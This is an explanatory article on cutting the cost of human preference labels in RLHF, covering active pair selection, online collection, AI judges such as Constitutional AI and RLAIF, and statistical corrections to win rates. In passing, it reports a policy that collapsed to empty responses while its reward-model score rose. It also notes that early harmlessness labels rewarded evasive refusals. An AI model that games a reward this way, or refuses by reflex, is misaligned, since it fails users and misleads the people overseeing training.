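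## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer can also get more from a labelling budget by choosing which pairs people judge. Most projects pair responses at random. In active selection, an algorithm scores many unlabelled pairs and sends annotators those whose labels should improve the reward model most. Liu and colleagues used a simple version when they searched for pairs like the ones their reward model had got wrong.

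### Why some pairs teach more than others

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues asked a model 16 times whether a comment about the water in fruit and vegetables was positive or negative. Their method rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair of answers to compare, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. A choice between two phrasings of the same answer shows little more than which wording people prefer, while a choice between different answers shows which one they consider correct.

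A label also adds little information when the reward model can already predict it, for instance when one response is gibberish. The useful pairs are those whose labels the model can't predict yet but could after learning more about what people want.

To find such pairs, a developer can train several reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights, and compare their predictions. Suppose there are ten models. When the two responses mean the same thing, all ten give each a 50% chance of winning. When the responses are "positive" and "Neutral.", five models give "positive" a 90% chance and five give it 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the developer can't distinguish the pairs by the average alone.

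Suppose an annotator then picks "positive" over "Neutral." Half of the reward models had given this choice nine times the probability that the others had, so the developer's confidence in that half should rise from 50% to 90%. A choice between the two phrasings would leave it at 50%. Expected information gain puts a number on the difference:

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the probability that each reward model predicts, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when both options are equally likely.

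| Measure | Same meaning (all predict 50%) | Different meanings (half predict 90%, half 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the average to an even split, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Annotators' mistakes reduce the gain. Agreement of 73% implies that 16% of labels are reversed, which would cut the 0.53 bits to 0.23.

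The share of informative pairs in the pool also limits how many labels selection can save. If only one pair in five is informative, even perfect selection can't cut the number of labels by more than a factor of five.

### Rules for choosing pairs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among a group of reward models, called an ensemble, to choose which video clips people would compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that they found this made results worse on some tasks. Training many full-size reward models also takes a lot of computing power. Newer methods usually train many small output networks on top of one shared language model.

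Cercola and colleagues train one reward model instead of an ensemble and calculate how far its last-layer weights could move without fitting the labels much worse. This gives a range of plausible scores for each response. They tested the method on a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, and used another reward model as the annotator. After 1,400 labels, their best setting predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. After 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. The random baseline scored lower with more labels, which suggests that the results are noisy.

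A rule for choosing pairs can favour good responses as well as informative comparisons. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward models at random and pairs the top-scoring response under one with the top-scoring response under the other. This concentrates labels on responses that might be the best. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that it needed far fewer labels than random pairs to reach high performance. The paper also tested a rule that simply favoured responses with high predicted scores, and one that chose the most informative pairs. The policy stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment measured improvements in the reward model alone.

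Optimal experimental design chooses pairs as a set, to limit the overlap in what their labels reveal. If two pairs both differ only in length, the second label is mostly redundant. A D-optimal design picks pairs that shrink the whole range of feature weights consistent with the labels. A G-optimal design picks pairs that shrink the widest error bar on any score gap. For a linear reward model, the width of an error bar depends mainly on which pairs people compare and hardly at all on which response wins, so a developer can plan a large batch in advance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this property to let many people answer at the same time.

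*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the policy itself. For each candidate pair, the method calculates how a label would change the policy's weights, then compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. It picks pairs whose effects are large and unlike those of the pairs already chosen. It rescales all the effects to the same size first, because otherwise response length would influence the choice.

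Tournaments offer a simpler approach. In a Swiss tournament, common in chess, each round pairs players with similar scores. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) start with random pairs, then in each round favour pairs whose outcome is closest to even, meaning those with a high p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. They simulated 100 items with known values and a judge who made random errors and sometimes declared a tie. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs gave a better estimate of the items' values only after more than 17,500 comparisons.

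This sevenfold saving may not carry over to reward models. The simulated items had no shared features, so a comparison gave no information about items outside it. With language models, the 100 items would be 100 responses to the same prompt, and 2,500 comparisons at two minutes each would take 83 hours. The method suits tasks that need a precise ranking of a fixed set, such as 100 chatbots.

### A guarantee that depends on the preferences

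Most guarantees for active selection cover the worst case, so they give the same number of labels whether people's preferences are clear or nearly even. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove an instance-dependent guarantee, which depends on the actual score gaps. They use a linear reward model and aim to rank the responses correctly in every pair from a fixed pool.

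Zhao and Jun point out that a wide error bar doesn't always need shrinking. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair of responses and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A G-optimal design would select the first pair because its gap is more uncertain. But that gap lies between 1 and 5, so the ranking is already settled. The second gap lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so either response could be better. For each pair, Zhao and Jun therefore take the width of the error bar on one side and subtract the size of the estimated gap. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and annotators judge the pair with the higher value.

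The number of labels in their guarantee grows with a quantity called ρ*:

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of [the largest, over all pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²]

The variance depends on how the developer divides a fixed labelling budget among the pairs. The best division gives more labels to pairs with small gaps, because an error of the same size is more likely to reverse their order.

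Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with pairs that share no features. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, 99 with a score gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows as 1/gap², so the close pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. If each of the others needs one unit of labels, a G-optimal design uses about 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, because it spreads labels almost evenly across all the pairs until the last one is settled. Their rule stops collecting labels for a pair once it is settled, so it uses about 99 + 100 = 199 units.

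They also prove that no equally reliable method can do much better, as long as preferences aren't too lopsided. If no score gap exceeds 2, every method needs at least about 0.84ρ* labels, times a factor that depends on the required confidence. If gaps can reach 4, the 0.84 falls to 0.14, which leaves more room for improvement.

Like other bounds of this kind, the guarantee doesn't give a usable count. The length of its opening phase grows with the square of the number of features, and for 4,096 features that phase alone requires more than 20 billion labels. The proof also requires the developer to collect fresh labels on all the chosen pairs at the end, because its error bars are valid only for labels that did not influence the choice of pairs.

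The simple scoring rule needs neither step. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a language model's fixed features and existing human labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule gave higher accuracy than random pairs and four other selection rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. The scoring rule also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

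Ranking every pair correctly may be the wrong goal for a developer, because it uses most of the labels on near ties, where choosing the worse response does little harm.

Guarantees for online training can require many more labels when preferences are lopsided. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025) shows that the number of labels earlier algorithms need grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Under exponential growth, extending the range from 4 to 8 could multiply the labels by e⁴, or about 55. With the paper's algorithm, the number grows only as a power of the range. The difference matters most for questions with one right answer, where nearly everyone makes the same choice.

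### Fresh labels and chosen labels

In papers on active selection, researchers often change two things at once. They choose which pairs to label, and they collect labels online (on responses from the current policy) instead of offline (on responses from the starting model). Online collection can save labels even when the pairs are random.

Offline labels become less useful as the policy improves. Suppose the starting model often ignores part of a question and later versions never do. Comparisons that penalise the omission remain correct, but they no longer help to choose between the responses the policy writes. Lin and colleagues generate new responses in every round because a policy that keeps training on old responses can't learn from anything better than those responses. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add that offline training needs varied, informative comparisons that someone has already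 gathered, so it only moves the problem of choosing pairs to an earlier stage.

Actively selected labels may lose their usefulness sooner than random ones, because the algorithm chose them to fill gaps in one model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different examples, then trained each version on the same three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A developer who plans to reuse labels for several models, as Nvidia has done, may therefore prefer to include many random pairs.

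Online collection also requires annotators to be available whenever the policy needs new labels. If the policy changes after every 64 labels and ten people spend two minutes on each comparison, a batch takes about 13 minutes. Collecting 20,000 labels would then take 67 hours of working time, plus the computing time between batches. That total is modest, but a data company that delivers labels weekly could not keep up, and there would be little time to check labels before training on them.

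### A tenfold saving with a simulated judge

Asghari and colleagues combined online collection with active selection in March 2026. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and they used 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science. Each cycle worked as follows:

1. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, which gave 120 possible pairs per prompt.
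2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one shared language model, predicted which response would win in each pair.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm chose the pair whose 100 predicted probabilities had the greatest variance.
4. A simulated judge picked a winner. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human labels. It scored both responses and drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
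5. The reward model, the ensemble and the policy were updated, and the next cycle began.

Each ensemble member adds the output of a fixed random network to the output of a trained one. The fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where labels are scarce, so their disagreement reflects missing knowledge. The whole ensemble increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

The policy used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At two minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, this would cut the cost of labelling from $167,000 to less than $17,000.

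The tenfold saving comes from online collection and active selection together. To separate their effects, Asghari and colleagues also trained a policy online with a random pair from each set of 16 responses. They trained a fourth policy periodically, with a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 labels. Both policies had higher win rates than the offline one, but neither matched the full method, as the newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out. Online collection and active selection therefore both helped.

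The gap between random and selected pairs in online collection isolates the effect of selection fairly well, because the only other difference was a larger output network, which did not improve the other methods. Asghari and colleagues give a factor only for the combined savings from online collection and selection. These savings multiply, so if online collection alone had cut the labels needed by a factor of three, selection would account for a further factor of just over three.

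The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because the training differed as well as the labels. For every labelled pair, online training also used about three unlabelled pairs scored by the reward model, most of which matched the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest, while offline training used random pairs. Online training also needed a correction that slightly raised the training signal for every response, because the win rate collapsed partway through without it.

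### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that, with a million labels, their method would match offline training on a billion. They did not run either experiment. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n online labels grows as n raised to the ratio of the two b values. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.5, with the same saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 70-fold.

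The training prompts allowed at most 200,000 labels per method, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If the online policy levelled off below that, the saving would be smaller. The projection shows that the advantage was growing within the experiment but is weak evidence for any particular saving at a million labels.

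### Random pairs as a strong baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., April 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection when both methods collected labels online. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their selection rule first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities.

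Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels and judged the final win rates against the starting model. Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. The table shows some of their results, most of them averaged over three runs.

| Judge and task | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, selected |
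|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, general instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork reward model, harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver reward model, harmlessness | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
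| DeBERTa reward model, general instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random pairs gave higher win rates in every case. Selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random pairs sometimes caused the model to collapse. The average loss of 9.6 points and the wide spread between runs are consistent with one run in three losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. In one collapse, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate measured by the reward model rose from 50% to over 70%.

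Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs may therefore help stabilise fragile models. Their results on general instructions weaken the case, since Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under the DeBERTa judge with selected pairs but not with random ones. With three runs per setting, a single collapse can determine which method looks safer.

Selection took 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free, but it matters much less when people do the judging. If renting the processor costs an assumed $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, while a two-minute human label costs 83 cents and one cycle can use dozens of labels. Selection would pay for itself if it saved even a small share of the labels, but in most of these experiments it saved none.

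Lin and colleagues tested a similar rule, based on large score gaps, and found that with Llama-2-7B it did well in the first round but later fell behind random pairs. In each round they generated 3,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts, chose 50 and had a reward model label them. Early on, some large gaps are confident mistakes, which labels correct. Once the scores are more accurate, a large gap usually means that the policy already ranks the pair correctly, so the label adds little information.

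Choosing pairs by Lin and colleagues' own rule led to responses with higher average scores than choosing pairs at random, across three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and WebGPT's questions. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, on only 100 prompts per task. They expect the choice of rule to matter less with larger models and noisier labels.

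### When the pair matters more than the label

Large gaps can also be an advantage. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of pairing responses from a pool of 30 language models, using UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts. A language model scored the chosen responses. They trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each set of pairs, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model each time. The table gives the gains over that model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

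| Rule | Pairs it chooses | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
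| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The rules that selected pairs with uncertain outcomes or two strong responses improved the policy less than random selection did. The two rules that combined uncertainty with a large gap improved it far more, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the advantage in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judges the responses, but the policy also improved on mathematics, precise instructions and factual questions.

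DeltaQwen helps explain the result. It uses no judge and labels each pair on the assumption that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better responses than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The policy still gained as much as with any other rule, so it needed a clear contrast between good and bad text rather than a verdict on an uncertain pair. By the information-gain formula, labeling a pair with such a clear contrast would provide almost no information. A developer who wants such pairs for DPO may not need people to judge them.

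Reward models benefited less from selection. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of the full original dataset, about a third fewer pairs than it contains. DeltaQwen's pairs produced a much worse reward model than randomly chosen pairs did, probably because they all came from the same two models and had little variety.

How much selection improved policies also depended on how Melikidze and colleagues trained them. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only in large datasets. Selection still reached its best results with far fewer pairs. Selection requires a lot of computing because 30 models respond to every prompt and annotators see only two of the responses.

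### Why the results differ

The two papers disagree partly because they use different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, but Oh and colleagues' baseline was random pairs online, which already had the benefit of fresh responses. The like-for-like comparison is between random and selected pairs online, where DeepMind's advantage must be less than tenfold.

The selection rules were also nearly opposite. DeepMind's rule chose pairs on which the ensemble disagreed, while the rule that Oh and colleagues tested chose pairs that the policy already ranked with confidence. They tested only that rule, so their negative result is weak evidence about ensembles.

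How the policy learns from the labels probably matters even more. A reward model can learn from an informative pair and then score many other responses for the policy to train on. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the pair has to be a good example as well as informative. This would explain why infomax, which resembles DeepMind's rule, did so poorly for DPO in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. It also fits Asghari and colleagues' finding that online training without a reward model was not competitive.

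Large batches can reduce the benefit of selection, because the scores used to choose pairs are up to date only for the first few labels and the highest-scoring pairs may all provide the same information. DeepMind updated its models after every 64 labels, each on a different prompt. Lin and colleagues chose 50 pairs at a time and adjusted the scores after each choice to avoid near-duplicates. A developer who orders thousands of labels at once would need a rule that spreads them across dissimilar pairs, such as experimental design.

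Model strength is a less convincing explanation. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models need so little steering that almost any pair will do, but DeepMind found a large benefit with a 9-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any model Oh and colleagues used. None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens with the most capable models.

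The main weakness of this evidence is its judges. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 relied on simulations, reward models or language models, except for Zhao and Jun's, which used existing human labels. Selection may work less well with people, because the pairs an ensemble is most uncertain about may also be the hard ones on which annotators agree least. DeepMind's simulated judge chose more randomly when its two scores were close, but it never overlooked a subtle mistake. The same judge also evaluated the final policies, so learning any quirk in its preferences counted as an improvement.

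A developer can test whether selection helps by labelling equal numbers of random and selected pairs, then training a reward model on each set. Both reward models need to be tested on the same set of random pairs, since selected pairs are unusually hard. A small test set could miss a useful reduction in the number of training labels needed. If accuracy rises one point with each doubling of the data, a selection method that halves the labels needed would raise accuracy by only one point for the same number of labels. If the two reward models disagree on 15% of test pairs, distinguishing a one-point difference from chance would take about 6,000 test labels. A tenfold reduction in labels needed would correspond to a gain of about 3.3 points, which could be detected with around 500 test labels.

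## Replacing human labels with AI labels

Most of the experiments on active selection used a model as the judge. Melikidze and colleagues say they did this to keep their experiments practical, not to fully replace human preferences. A developer who does the same in real training can buy fewer human labels, or none. How well this works depends on how closely the model's choices match people's and whether its mistakes are random or systematic.

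### How a language model judges a pair

The developer gives a language model instructions, the user's request and both responses, and asks which response is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next word. If these were 60% and 40%, the reward model trained on a 60% preference for the first response. An AI label can therefore record a near tie, unlike a single human label that only names the better response.

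The order of the two responses affects which one an AI labeler prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the responses, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. They had the model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so that a preference based only on position comes out close to a tie.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before answering raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Longer prompts could lower agreement, as when adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%. The size of the judge mattered most, with agreement ranging from 62.7% for the smallest model to 78.0% for the largest.

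Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including showing the model each pair in both orders, while a human label from Google's labelling service cost $0.67. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 pairs in their summarisation dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI or $62,000 with humans.

A judge can also score one response at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that such scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. But direct scoring lets a developer skip both the comparisons and the reward model. Lee and colleagues had a small PaLM 2 model score each summary from 1 to 10 during policy training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the researchers trained a reward model on the same small model's comparisons.

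### A few pages of text in place of many labels

With an AI judge, people contribute mainly by writing the instructions. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) told their judge to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then its clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items. A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, and it is sometimes written for a single prompt. A rubric for a question about a painkiller might require the answer to state the maximum dose and warn about alcohol. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gave their AI judges almost the same guidelines as their human annotators, plus up to eight labelled examples.

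In an early and extreme version, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, a helpful model responded to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, criticised its own response according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. Its critique was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten response advised against hacking. Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the rewritten responses.

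In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another language model picked the less harmful one. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. This gave 182,831 comparisons. Human labels for the same pairs would have cost about $152,000, at two minutes each and $25 an hour. Bai and colleagues combined the AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still provided 43% of the labels.

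Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison somewhat favored the AI labels, because Anthropic had changed its standard for harmlessness since collecting the human ones. It had originally asked workers simply to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. In the final test, it told workers to prefer responses that explained their objections.

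Written principles also make it easier to change standards. A developer can edit a sentence and have the AI judge relabel the whole dataset, but would otherwise have to buy new human labels. When some of their trained models became too harsh with users, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory responses, which seemed to help. Outsiders can also read and criticise 16 principles much more easily than 180,000 labels.

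A few hundred words of principles can replace 180,000 labels, despite holding less information, because the judge has already learned from its training text what people mean by words like "polite" and "dangerous". The method should therefore work best for widely shared standards, and less well for a company's house style or for questions on which users disagree. Whoever writes the principles decides those questions. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and recommend that a larger group develop future ones.

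### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more directly. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, trained a policy against each, and had people judge the policies' responses.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward-model accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
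| Reward-model accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| Win rate over the starting model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Win rate over the starting model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Share of harmless responses (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Much of both policies' lead on summaries came from writing longer ones, but the two were still about equal after adjusting for length.

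The AI labels produced less accurate reward models but equally good policies. The accuracy test favoured the human labels, because the same pool of annotators supplied both the test answers and the human training labels. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly among the AI labels. A simple judging prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy and a detailed prompt produced one with 74.2%, but people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

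Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI labels, so their results don't show whether more AI labels would have done better. Training one reward model on both sets didn't help. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a newer comparison, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO on labels from GPT-4o, on the original human labels, and on human labels they had cleaned by flipping those that a reward model disagreed with. However, an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the final responses. The table gives win rates over the starting model on 4,000 test prompts for each dataset.

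| Labels | Anthropic's dialogue data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Cleaned human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gaps between the GPT-4o labels and the original human labels are small enough to be due to chance. On the dialogue data, cleaning the labels mattered more than whether a person or a model had supplied them.

### What agreement with people can show

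Newer AI judges don't agree with people much more often than older ones did. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote 65% of the time. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's labels matched human preferences 68% of the time. The two figures come from different data, but one might have expected a bigger improvement from a much more capable model.

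This is probably because human disagreement limits how often any predictor can match human labels. When annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, the limit is between 73% and 84%. It is lower when they agree less often, so a judge with a 68% agreement rate could be mediocre or excellent. Lee and colleagues' 78% on summaries looks better partly because they excluded pairs the annotators were unsure about.

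Expert judgement is a harder test. *EuroExec* (2026) finds that frontier models fall short of experts on decisions that European executives face. One frontier model, used as a judge in the study, behaved as earlier studies of AI judges had described. The paper also warns that its numbers would have been different with another group of experts.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

A developer can have a model judge the easy pairs and people judge the rest. Suppose that 70% of pairs are clear and 30% are hard, and that people and the model pick the better response at these rates:

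| Who judges | Clear pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 75% | 84% |
| Model | 90% | 57% | 80% |
| Model on clear pairs, people on hard ones | 90% | 75% | 85.5% |

The mixture is more accurate than either alone and needs only 30% of the human work. But it is more accurate only if people are better than the model at the hard pairs. If people were also only 57% accurate on those pairs, the developer would pay for human labels without gaining accuracy. A router therefore has to find the pairs on which people do better, which are not always the pairs on which the model is unsure.

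Miranda and colleagues built a router of this kind in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), using the MultiPref dataset. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if the pairs were divided in a given way between people and an AI judge, then searched for the division with the best predicted performance. The resulting mixtures gave better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels, which suggests that sending people the most difficult or dangerous prompts would miss some of the benefit.

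Other routers choose among more than two options. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), written for online shops, separates cases that a model can label immediately from those where step-by-step reasoning is likely to help and those that need a person. The shop can reuse the human labels to improve its prompts and rules. The paper treats human review as correct, though it concedes people can be inconsistent on subjective rules. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a related method by Jung and colleagues, which passes a pair on when the judge's confidence is low and aims to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people.

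### Does 6% of the human labels suffice?

Xu and colleagues report that their method, RLTHF, matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. The developer keeps the labels it agrees with most and flips those it disagrees with most. People judge a batch of the doubtful pairs that come next, equal to 4% of the quarter.
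4. The developer trains a new reward model on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and repeats the cycle.
5. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

For Anthropic's dialogue data, 6% of the labels (about 9,700 comparisons) raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For the Reddit summaries, 7% (about 6,500 comparisons) raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the relabelled data had win rates of 58.1% and 62.3%, higher than those of policies trained on the cleaned human labels.

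The "human" labels in this experiment were a cleaned version of the labels people had given. Xu and colleagues used these cleaned labels as the correct answers, both for the corrections and for measuring accuracy. They had flipped 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels because they conflicted with a reward model's predictions. The simulated annotators were therefore far more consistent than the real ones, whose labels matched the cleaned labels on only 75% of the dialogue pairs, about as often as GPT-4o's did. A reward model could also predict the cleaned labels, which suits a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes.

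Real annotators would probably have to label more pairs. If every flipped label had been a random mistake, the multiplier for random error would raise the 6% to about 24% and the 7% to about 19%. Xu and colleagues reply that annotators could take more care with far fewer pairs to judge, and that the cleaned labels trained better policies. Both points are reasonable, but each careful label costs more. The experiment supports a large saving in human labels but doesn't establish that the saving is fifteenfold.

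Human labels can add almost nothing when they are simply mixed with AI labels. In a version of their method that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, Xu and colleagues counted each human label once instead of four times and kept the doubtful AI labels they had been leaving out. After five rounds on the dialogue data, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The AI labels had overwhelmed the human corrections. The same problem may explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing by combining human and AI labels.

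### Correcting a win rate with a few human labels

Measuring a policy's win rate is simpler than training a reward model because the developer needs only one number. To estimate it, the developer can use prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large set of AI labels with a small set of human labels.

Count each label as 1 if it favours the new policy and 0 if it favours the baseline. The developer collects AI labels on a very large number of pairs and human labels on n of them, then calculates:

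win rate = AI average over all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) over the n pairs

The second term removes the judge's bias. It equals 0 when the person and the judge agree, and 1 or −1 when they don't. Suppose the two policies are evenly matched, the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, and its errors go equally in both directions. The difference then has a variance of 0.15, while a human label alone has a variance of 0.25. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the developer needs 60% as many human labels as before (0.15/0.25). At 95% agreement, the figure is 20%.

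Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, improve on this by giving the AI labels a weight that reflects how informative they are:

win rate = human average over the n pairs + w × (AI average over all pairs − AI average over the n pairs)

With the best weight, the share of human labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. In the balanced case, ρ and the best weight both equal 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate.

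| Agreement between judge and people | Human labels needed, AI labels at full weight | Human labels needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 128% | 87% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 85% | 60% | 51% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% |

When an AI judge agrees with human labels less than 75% of the time, using its labels at full weight is worse than ignoring them. Estimating a 50% win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 human labels without a judge, 540 with a judge that has 85% agreement, and 930 with one that has 68% agreement, the rate for GPT-5.2.

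The savings Zhou and colleagues measured are near the low end of the table. On Chatbot Arena's data, GPT-4 saved an average of 12.2% of the human labels across pairs of language models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters saved 8.3%. Fine-tuning it on people's votes about other models raised the saving to 24.8%, but that saving depended on thousands of existing human labels. Using the AI labels alone gave a large error with both judges.

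*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's errors can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the newest models often have no better judge available. The reduction in the paper's experiments was even smaller.

Human disagreement is the other limit on the saving. Even if the judge could predict exactly what share of people would choose each response, the largest possible saving on balanced pairs is 2A − 1, where A is now how often two people agree. That is 46% for annotators who agree 73% of the time and 26% for those who agree 63% of the time. A judge can agree with people 95% of the time only where people agree with each other at least 90% of the time.

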